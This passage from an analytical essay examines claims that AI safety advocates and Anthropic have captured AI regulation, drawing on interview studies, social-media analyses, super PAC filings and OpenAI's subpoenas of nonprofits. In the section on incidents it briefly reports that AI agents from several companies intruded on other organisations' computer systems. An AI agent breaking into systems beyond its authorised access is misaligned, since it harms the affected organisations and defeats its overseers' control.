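Other critics worry that AI companies will face too little regulation. In the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published after Amodei's September essay, Noah (2026) warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was slowing its own work.

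Part of Legum's criticism is now out of date. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks, and Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to stop a release. But six weeks is a short delay, and a company risks little by proposing a law that Congress is unlikely to pass soon.

The political communication scholar David Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objects that Anthropic is winning the commercial race. The company was then preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

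Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of METR with the supervisors inside banks, because the government can punish a bank that ignores its supervisors and METR has no such power. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary evaluation, but a weaker one against the November plan, which would make evaluators part of a law. Karpf could still reasonably wait to see that law before trusting it.

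*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) is the most developed version of this criticism. It borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 studied how file-sharing services such as Napster and Kazaa dealt with copyright. A company that wants to reduce the burden of a law can avoid it, as these services tried to do through the design of their software, or change it, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies now use technology to do both.

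Their examples of avoidance mostly concern privacy. A company that trains on synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) may claim that rules about personal information and consent no longer apply. Meta can present encrypted messaging as a benefit to users, which it is, but encryption also spares the company the cost of answering demands for message contents.

The second route involves safety. Yew and Judge think open-source releases, evaluations and alignment techniques can all steer regulators away from binding requirements and towards standards the industry controls. Evaluations are the clearest example, because a company that designs the tests becomes the technical authority on what counts as safe. It can also make voluntary promises about what it will do if a model does badly, and argue that the science is too young for firm rules. Yew and Judge quote Amodei's 2024 response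 to SB 1047, which called the field's "nascency" a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023, OpenAI had told the government to help develop such tests, which it also described as "nascent".

Yew and Judge argue only that officials who judge a safety method by its stated purpose alone may overlook its effect on the law. They do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people, or that the companies are lying about their purpose. This narrow claim is hard to refute, since almost any useful safety work could also persuade someone that regulation can wait. The science of testing is at an early stage, which is a valid reason for caution about detailed rules even when a company with something to lose makes the point.

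SB 53 is some evidence for their view. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. These frameworks began as voluntary promises and now have legal force, but developers still decide much of what they contain. Illinois moved away from this approach by adding outside audits. The voluntary White House Accord is weaker evidence, because an administration that disliked regulation would probably have preferred voluntary commitments anyway.

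The AI Now Institute reasons similarly when it warns that industry-led safety work is weakening military standards. Yew and Judge also cite research that made the same complaint about AI ethics. In 2019 the researcher Rodrigo Ochigame argued that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to replace strict rules with principles they could apply themselves. Companies can evidently use either field this way, so the tactic does not depend on fears of extinction.

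Both authors worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, a well-known AI safety centre that Open Philanthropy helped to start. Their affiliations make it harder to see AI safety advocates as a disciplined network.

### What 17 interviews found

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with people who had watched the companies at work, whereas most arguments about capture rest on a few quotations and a theory of motive. Wei held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and the rest with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe. One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

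The study counts a policy as regulatory capture only if it both harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so a good law that a company supported does not qualify. Wei showed each expert a list of 15 ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
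| Advocacy | Lobby through meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or release only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence coverage through sponsorship and personal ties | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours to politicians | 4 |
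| Revolving door, relationship networks, group identity, capture of private regulators, public relations | Influence officials through jobs, friendships, shared loyalties, auditors or public opinion | 3 to 6 each |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of rule-makers | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Private threats | Coerce officials | 0 |

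Companies usually used agenda-setting to oppose regulation. They told officials that rules would help China win a race, or that the country had to choose between safety and innovation. They also promoted their own safety policies as a model for the law, much as Yew and Judge describe. One AI ethics researcher said that focusing on text and images lets companies avoid questions about police and military uses.

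The experts disagreed about the revolving door between government and industry. One gave the example of a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who joined Microsoft. The company became the only one with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Several interviewees also said that industry can influence auditors and model evaluators, for example because they attend the same events as company staff.

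Most of the experts feared that the companies would get weak rules or none. Only three mentioned companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said AI developers had not yet found a way to make money, so they had no reason to protect their market. The other thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a single training run might cost a billion dollars. The second reason has grown stronger, but the first no longer holds because the leading companies now have large revenues to defend.

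The results therefore favour the AI ethics version over Sacks's, though most interviewees did not think capture had already happened, and Wei and colleagues warn against saying that it had. They also found little agreement about the public interest. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm was widely shared. Without agreement on the goal, people can disagree about whether the same law was captured.

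The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before the state laws passed. The researchers' affiliations and funding also matter. Wei was a fellow in technology and security policy at RAND and was affiliated with Harvard Law School, and the other three were at Harvard. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center carried out the project with gifts from RAND's supporters. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, had given RAND money for technology policy in 2023, so it may have helped pay for this study of how AI companies influence government.

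That possible link does not discredit the interviews. But the interview questions covered only companies, so the study could not have found that a safety group or a foundation had captured policy. The study mentions only in passing that other special interests can influence policy too. A matching study of nonprofits, with questions about RAND itself, would be very useful.

### Alexander's three replies

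In October 2026 Scott Alexander tried to refute three versions of the claim that AI companies promote safety for commercial reasons. In the first, companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. In the second, talk of extinction distracts people from nearer problems such as plagiarism and water use. In the third and most popular, companies want rules that leave the field to a few large firms. He says all three are clearly false, and gives three reasons.

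His first point is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of researchers, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Both began warning the public in 2023, Hinton after leaving Google. Others were willing to give up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the award, says he is not worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

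This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It is much weaker evidence about how they use it, because Yandle's model assumes that the Baptists are sincere and that their sincerity gives the bootleggers cover. Warnings about AI could likewise be more useful to a company that wants a particular rule when they come from more independent and respected people.

Alexander's second reason is that leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In a 2017 interview, when he worked at OpenAI, he said he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. That year he hired Page Hedley to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international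 body similar to NATO. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

The reply is a good answer to the accusation that Amodei made up his fears to sell Claude. But his sincerity in 2013 doesn't show that a disinterested person would choose the rules he supports in 2026, since people with large financial interests easily come to believe that what suits them is right. The story also gives critics of the network a connection they could use. Hedley, who now runs Guidelight and helped organise the July letter on pacing AI, was working for Amodei on nearly the same idea nine years earlier. Both men may simply have kept the same belief, but they have worked together since before the period that a list of their recent jobs would show.

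The same story gives reason to doubt that we can learn much about a company from one executive's beliefs. According to Alexander, Amodei's faction at OpenAI, which put safety first, usually lost to Brockman's, which put business first.

The third reason is that these plots would be "incredibly dumb" as business plans. Events in 2026 partly support this. If a company tells officials that its products are dangerous, they may believe it and restrict the company. The export controls imposed on Anthropic in June hurt the company, so they were not what it would have wanted if it sought regulation as a barrier against competitors.

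But a risky plan isn't necessarily stupid, and Anthropic sold its shares to the public a few months after that setback. The sale doesn't prove that the warnings helped, since investors could also see growing revenue and good models. Alexander's argument is most convincing against the idea of a plot to frighten the world into granting a monopoly. It is weaker against the charge of ordinary lobbying, in which a company expects some regulation anyway and tries to make the rules resemble what it already does. The best example of distraction is the British government's decision to drop bias from its AI institute's work. Although the government made that choice, it shows that attention to severe risks can displace other concerns.

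### Critics inside the safety camp

Some of the harshest attacks on Anthropic now come from people who share its stated fears. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short open letter that appeared around the time of the company's share sale, says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The technology blog Microsiervos covered the letter in *El manifiesto misantrópico* on November 22, 2026.

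Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed. Their organisations are among the oldest and best known in AI safety. Other signatories include the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, the economist Oliver Hart and Rumman Chowdhury, who had also signed the evaluators' letter. Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, is the most surprising name next to Soares, who wants to stop the race to superintelligence, because Verdon helped found a movement to speed up technological progress.

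The phrase "self-serving regulation" made it easier for such people to sign the same text. Verdon can read it as rules so strict that they crush startups, and Soares as rules too weak to stop a catastrophe. The statement also looks like a coalition of Baptists and bootleggers. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company, may well believe what they signed, but their businesses could also gain if customers and recruits thought less of Anthropic.

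Connor Williams criticised the movement more than the company. In his November article, he argued that effective altruism had become too close to AI companies and "too open to handing the future to AI", and that humanists should take the lead instead. Some people in and around the AI industry think that advanced AI might eventually deserve to take over from humanity, a view critics call successionism. If the people who judge AI safety held this view, they might accept an outcome that most of the public would regard as the disaster they were hired to prevent.

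Williams has a solid case on the first point, because the movement's largest funder holds a valuable stake in Anthropic and many of the movement's likely future donors work there. He has a weaker case that the movement is too close to the industry to oppose it. Its leading policy groups rejected the federal draft of June 2026, although most AI companies wanted a national standard. They also campaigned for audits that companies had resisted. The financial ties may more strongly affect what groups say about Anthropic, or whether they demand a complete halt.

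Vitalik Buterin, whose gift supplied most of the Future of Life Institute's money, objected to the strategy behind safety-minded AI companies. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) responds to another essay by Alexander, which opposed the idea that worried employees should immediately resign and warn the public. According to Buterin, Alexander wanted to keep open a plan in which the more responsible companies race ahead, use their lead to make a powerful model safer, and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin thinks this plan differs in tone from an openly nationalist race for dominance but is much the same in practice. He says he has only medium confidence in this view.

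Amodei rejects that description of Anthropic's strategy. In his November essay he wrote that a "Race to the Top" means setting an example that competitors feel pressure to copy, for instance because talented people choose employers with better practices. He denied that it means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He conceded that the example works better when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Buterin and the statement's signatories could accept all of this and still think the strategy's harms outweigh its benefits.

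### Who would be controlling whom

Sacks has made two accusations that are hard to reconcile. He has accused Anthropic of shrewdly exploiting the movement's ideas, but in his September 2026 post about "minders" he claimed that the movement controls the companies.

He could reconcile them by treating Anthropic as part of the movement and its competitors as the victims. Outside evaluators would then burden OpenAI and Google while sparing Anthropic. Anthropic was the first to let METR in, but on this theory it had little to lose by doing so. If the theory is right, METR should be consistently gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI when their models and safeguards have similar faults. Anyone can check this as reports appear.

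Disputes between companies and safety groups are the best guide to which side has more power. Companies won on SB 1047 and avoided outside audits in SB 53, and OpenAI set much tighter terms for its evaluators than they had asked for. The groups won on audits in Illinois. Soares and Tegmark could not stop Anthropic from building more powerful models and had to resort to a public letter. A network that controlled the companies should have won more of these disputes, and a company that controlled the network would be unlikely to let two of the network's best-known leaders sign that letter.

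Both charges can still be partly true if neither side controls the other. Safety groups can persuade legislators that catastrophic risk deserves a law, and companies can then influence what the law requires. In July 2024, for example, Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, the safety groups' bill, including less power for the state to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted many of the changes, and Anthropic became more favourable to the bill. The safety groups had got catastrophic risk onto the agenda, but the bill was milder after Anthropic's requests. This outcome is close to what critics from AI ethics would have predicted and almost the reverse of Sacks's charge.

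## Who promoted the critique, and political spending on both sides

David Sacks had been attacking AI safety groups for almost a year before other officials joined him in September 2026. In November 2025, a month after he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, he wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Fortune reported that he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the newsletter writer who had added up grants for work on existential risk. Sacks claimed that this money had changed public opinion, but her totals measure only how much donors gave.

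### From newsletters to the Pentagon

Smaller outlets continued the critique. In June 2026, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called Humans First, a populist group that campaigns against the AI companies, "a censorship vehicle" that effective altruists had disguised as a conservative cause. Part of the article is accurate. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room*, discussed founding the group with the two heads of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. One of the two heads set it up in January with a colleague. A group that looks like a popular uprising should disclose those origins, but the founders' jobs are not evidence that the group wants to censor anyone.

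Jacob Coxon's resignation on September 8 made this a national argument. The first reactions on the right were mixed. The Daily Wire, a conservative site, said the situation was "pretty bad" whether or not the people raising fears were sincere. Around mid-September, a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. At about the same time, President Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Sacks's post about "EA minders" and the article by the Foundation for Freedom Online followed within days.

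These statements covered different subjects. Trump denied the danger. The Pentagon, in its slogan, questioned a movement's loyalty, and Defense Secretary Hegseth complained of rhetoric used to "strong arm the United States military into submission", a grievance about the Pentagon's own dealings with AI companies. Only Sacks and the foundation described a network trying to take control of regulation.

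Little in the administration's behaviour that spring suggested the campaign was coming. In May, Platformer had reported that accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, were losing influence while the White House considered safety tests for new models. Nolan and Forlini think opponents of regulation attacked effective altruism to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. That would explain the timing, but it is their interpretation of the officials' motives. They also cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The poll can't show whether the campaign backfired, because Coxon's warning was spreading in the same weeks.

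### What Johnston counted

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), an article in the newsletter Model Republic, is the most detailed attempt to find out who was behind the September posts. With the help of AI tools, Tyler Johnston ran keyword searches on X, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts promoting the critique. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

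All nine had been around for a long time, and each rose sharply right after Coxon resigned. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay on pacing AI, which praised METR, also drew attention to the evaluators. The most active accounts included the White House, the venture capital firm a16z, the podcast *All-In*, which Sacks co-hosts, and three political groups that oppose AI regulation (Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future). Johnston concluded that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

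He also found frequent posters with no known ties to the industry, including the technology commentator Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few were on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismisses the fears as industry hype.

Johnston chose the accounts because they were spreading the critique, so his ranking shows which of them posted most, but not what share of all hostile posts came from the industry. If 20,000 ordinary users had each posted one attack, their posts would have outnumbered his whole collection, but none of those users would have looked like an active account. Groups set up to fight AI regulation can also be expected to post about it constantly. A count of posts doesn't measure how many people read or believed them.

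The keyword searches and AI tools add some uncertainty. A search for "doomer" will find posts defending doomers as well as posts mocking them, and software can easily misclassify sarcasm. The usual check is to have a second person sort a sample of the posts without knowing who wrote them.

The lack of a comparison group matters more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that X normally carries 10,000 posts a day about AI safety and that 10% are hostile. If a dramatic resignation raises the total to 100,000 and the hostile share stays at 10%, hostile posts will rise from 1,000 to 10,000. A graph of hostile posts alone would show a tenfold jump even though nobody had organised anything. Coxon's thread had 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote, so a large increase in posts of every kind was likely. Lambert (2026) suggested in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that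 the thread spread so far because the break-in at Hugging Face and an AI breakthrough in mathematics had already made outsiders pay attention.

Johnston could have tested his theory by counting posts from safety advocates over the same days, or by checking whether accounts with industry ties increased their attacks more than unaffiliated critics did. A similar study of the safety side would probably find some organised messaging too. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer described a Bay Area gathering where Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, and other panelists discussed how to talk to ordinary people about an AI catastrophe.

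Johnston has a stake in the dispute too. He runs The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and campaigns to make them more accountable. He had made a similar accusation in January in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026), which pointed to suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced chips out of China.

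Payments would be much better evidence of a campaign than a graph of posts, and Model Republic later found signs of them. Its November article, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, reports that more than 80 influencers were probably paid over more than a year to promote articles favourable to the industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future. For most of the other posts, the influencers disclosed nothing, so the outlet had to infer payment.

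### Election money

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A 501(c)(4), a nonprofit named after a section of the tax code, can campaign on issues and do some election work without naming its donors. Both sides of the AI dispute use both types of group, and the fundraising totals they announce can differ greatly from the amounts in their filings.

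Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Its filings list only $80.8 million in receipts, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's tracker of political money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. These four people supplied about 93% of the reported money. The remaining $59 million or so could be pledges, or gifts to Build American AI, which does not have to report them.

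Fundraising for the network's main committee seems to have nearly stopped in the spring. The committee raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to the news site NOTUS, and another $25.2 million in the first three months of 2026, according to its FEC report (2026). The two sums roughly equal the tracker's figure for the whole election cycle. A spokesman for a rival group, Public First, told The Intercept that the network's "biggest backers are walking away", a remark repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The figures fit that claim, but the donors may have switched to the nonprofit, where their gifts aren't public.

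Some of the network's spending is also hard to trace. Its two main affiliates routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, and the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained that this hid which consultants and advertisers they had paid. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. The FEC could not rule on the complaint because it had too few members.

Public First began as a response to Leading the Future and supports stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, whose other group advertised against the federal draft in June, leads its committee for Democrats, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, leads its committee for Republicans. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the committees' parent nonprofit, Public First Action, claimed at the end of June to have raised more than $80 million,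 but outsiders can't check that total.

Three weeks later, Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million to Public First Action, bringing its total support to $40 million. If the nonprofit's own figure was right, Anthropic had supplied up to 40% of its money by then. The company says neither gift can be used to influence the election of any candidate, though the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had suggested otherwise about the first. The restriction is real, but it achieves less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

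Anthropic's staff can give directly to groups that support candidates. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from Dario Amodei and about $2.2 million from five other employees. By late October the network's super PACs had reported $12.9 million in receipts but $23.3 million in spending. Committees must report large election expenses within a day or two but donations less often, so part of the gap may be donations not yet reported. Much of the rest probably came from the parent nonprofit.

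Even less is known about Innovation Council Action, which Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to Trump, launched in March with a promise to spend $100 million. In Fox News's *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*, he said the group would support officials who stood with the president on AI and "hold accountable the ones who don't". Nearly three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no federal election spending by the group, and a video it had posted on YouTube had 15 views. The group replied that reports of its spending and structure were accurate.

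MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* reported that Budowich did not plan to name the Innovation Council's donors. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found a Utah filing that names three of the group's directors. Two of them are the president and the chief operating officer of Craft Ventures, the investment firm Sacks founded. Sacks had publicly welcomed the group's launch. The filing is good evidence that he and the group are closely connected, but not that he or his firm funds it.

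| Network | Announced | Reported receipts | Reported election spending | Known donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $140 million raised | $80.8 million | $37.6 million | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans |
| Innovation Council Action | $100 million to be spent | None public | None found by June | None |
| Public First | $80 million raised by June | $12.9 million in its super PACs | $23.3 million by late October | Anthropic (for non-election work), Amodei and other Anthropic staff |

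The industry's main network had about 60% more reported election spending than Public First. Comparing announced totals makes the two sides look closer, but it mixes money for elections with money for education and research. The same problem affects comparisons with philanthropic grants for AI safety.

The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting him, depending on the count. Bores, the better-funded candidate, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't fit either side's theory very well. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If he is right, it was another case of influence over the agenda.

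Both networks then became cautious. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The most the industry spent on one of those races was nearly $5 million, in support of Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The month before, Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

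A network's win rate in elections is a poor measure of its power. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how cryptocurrency groups raise their win rates by giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. Leading the Future copied its structure from the largest of those groups and also spent mostly on safe seats that autumn. This spending may still earn politicians' goodwill, which could matter more than the election results when Congress next votes on state AI laws.

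### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI also suspected its critics of secretly working together, and in 2025 it used subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, to look for proof. Elon Musk had sued the company, arguing that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission, and several nonprofits had opposed its plan to restructure. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and six other nonprofits for their communications about Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

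Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the timing of the opposition had raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination". Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit, so it was reasonable to ask about its contact with him. But OpenAI also demanded Encode's communications about SB 53, the California safety bill that the company had lobbied against, and it is much less clear what those had to do with Musk.

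Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied on X that Musk was not behind the group and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Johnston, whose Midas Project had also received a subpoena, denied taking money from Musk. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which had not received one, pointed out that much of the safety community was highly critical of Musk's own company, xAI. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

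Whatever OpenAI intended, the subpoenas were costly for small organisations, which need lawyers to answer them. Many nonprofit leaders feared retaliation and would speak to Zeff only anonymously. The Stanford Internet Observatory had faced similar pressure from congressional demands and lawsuits. OpenAI took similar opinions voiced at a convenient time as a sign of coordination, as Wang later did in making the case against the safety groups. A month before Kwon gave his explanation, OpenAI's president and his wife had together given $25 million to Leading the Future, which wants to override state laws like the one Encode supported.

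### When a critic's interests matter

Whether the critique is right doesn't depend on who promotes it. METR does share a building with employees of AI companies, and that is true even when an investor in AI companies points it out. Whether Sacks is right about fixed costs depends on which companies a law covers and what compliance costs them, and people can check both without knowing about his investments.

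A source's interests matter more when a claim depends on its word or judgment. Outsiders cannot verify Public First Action's fundraising total or Innovation Council Action's budget. Johnston had to choose which accounts to study, and someone who disliked AI regulation might have chosen differently. Publishing the full list of accounts and posts would let someone with the opposite sympathies repeat the study.

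An accusation is also weak evidence on its own when the accuser has an interest in making it. Andreessen and Horowitz have put $50 million into a campaign for lighter regulation, so they would have reason to call AI safety a racket whether or not it was one. A safety group that raises money from people who fear AI would likewise have reason to call a new model alarming. In both cases we have to look at the documents or test results behind the claim.

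By the same rule, Anthropic's $40 million is a good reason to read closely any amendment the company proposes, but not an argument against the RAISE Act. Critics who attack both sides are useful because a single financial interest can't easily explain what they say. Legum, for example, is a critic of Amodei's safety proposals and also founded the newsletter Popular Information. Its article *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* revealed that Innovation Council had posted and then withdrawn web pages describing worries about AI safety, jobs and energy use as "hoaxes".

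## Other explanations for the prominence of AI safety groups

AI safety groups may have become prominent for reasons other than capture. They started early, and few other people had the expertise or the money. Some of their warnings proved correct, many experts and voters agree with them, and they form an unusually close community. These explanations can all be true at once, and some are compatible with the critics' case.

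### Early entry

Officials who face a new problem want proposals quickly, so they tend to listen to people who already have them. The political scientist John Kingdon found in the 1980s that advocates often work out a solution years in advance, wait for a problem to attach it to, and have only a short time to act before attention moves elsewhere.

Another explanation is that AI safety groups were working on the subject long before politicians took an interest. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that "labored almost alone" for close to a decade. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the publication that most academics had until quite recently dismissed the subject as "very fringe". When ChatGPT made politicians curious, those academics had few proposals ready, while the safety groups already had trained fellows, a Georgetown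 think tank and, by the summer of 2023, a suggested threshold for regulating large models.

The timing fits this explanation well, because we would expect an early starter's advantage to shrink as others arrive. The groups' influence in Washington was greatest in 2023 and had declined by 2025, when many more people were offering politicians advice about AI.

But AI ethics researchers were early too. The AI Now Institute was founded in 2017, and the Biden White House published its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which mostly addressed present harms, about eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Early entry helps explain why the 2023 executive order included both camps' concerns, but not why some officials found loss of control more urgent than present harms. The safety groups also needed funding in the years before officials wanted their advice, so a critic can accept that early entry mattered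 and add that donors paid for it.

### Scarce experts and few other funders

If few people can do a job and few donors will pay for it, the same names will appear repeatedly on letters, committees and grant lists. Universities could not easily supply more experts on the most advanced models. According to the publication Transformer, training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and the average doctoral stipend in computer science was about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Federal agencies had little interest in alignment research, so nonprofits turned to donors who were already worried about AI. Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into the field since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, though Transformer has published a long criticism of the people Coefficient Giving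 funds.

The shortage of people is easing. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme now rejects nearly as large a share of applicants as Harvard does. A commenter on the Transformer article wrote that Britain's AI institute could fund only half of the projects it wanted to support in a £15 million grant round. These examples suggest that money and places are now scarcer than capable applicants.

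The field is also partly responsible for its own shortage of people. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said that an unknown applicant is "literally a random person from the internet" whom he has to vet, and that hiring someone he knows is much easier. Most employers feel this way, but in a field this small, the preference helps keep the number of people low. AI companies add to the shortage by restricting access to their best models.

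A shortage of experts can explain why officials keep consulting the same people, but it does not make their advice sound. The explanation would fail if companies and officials still relied mainly on METR after firms such as Booz Allen had received the same access and proved equally capable.

### Incidents and faster progress

Warnings gain credibility when something like the predicted event happens. By October 2026, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all intruded on other organisations' computer systems (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). These intrusions help explain why an administration hostile to the safety movement began testing and restricting AI models that year.

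AI also improved faster than most specialists had expected, which made people who had warned of rapid progress look better informed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. On average, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060, and between 2016 and 2022 the date had moved by only one year. The researchers also thought it would take 27 years to reach a 50% chance that AI could solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Less than three years later, as Lambert observed, an AI breakthrough in mathematics was already making outsiders pay attention.

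Yet the same survey shows that researchers can expect faster AI without expecting more danger. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similar did not change between 2022 and 2023. On a related question, the share who saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

The incidents of 2026 may have affected researchers more than ChatGPT did. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. In 2023, only about 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ, so the gap does not measure how many people changed their minds.

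The effect of an incident also depends on how people interpret it. A model's break-in can be described as an early loss of control or as a lapse in computer security. Safety groups had the vocabulary and press contacts to get the first description accepted, which is part of what the Foundation for Freedom Online complains about. But they did not invent the break-in at Hugging Face. A bigger problem for this explanation is that the groups lost influence in Washington in 2025 while AI kept improving.

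### What AI researchers think

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, works at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley with ties to the AI safety community. For the 2023 survey, she and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year in any of six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% took part. Each received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

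| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

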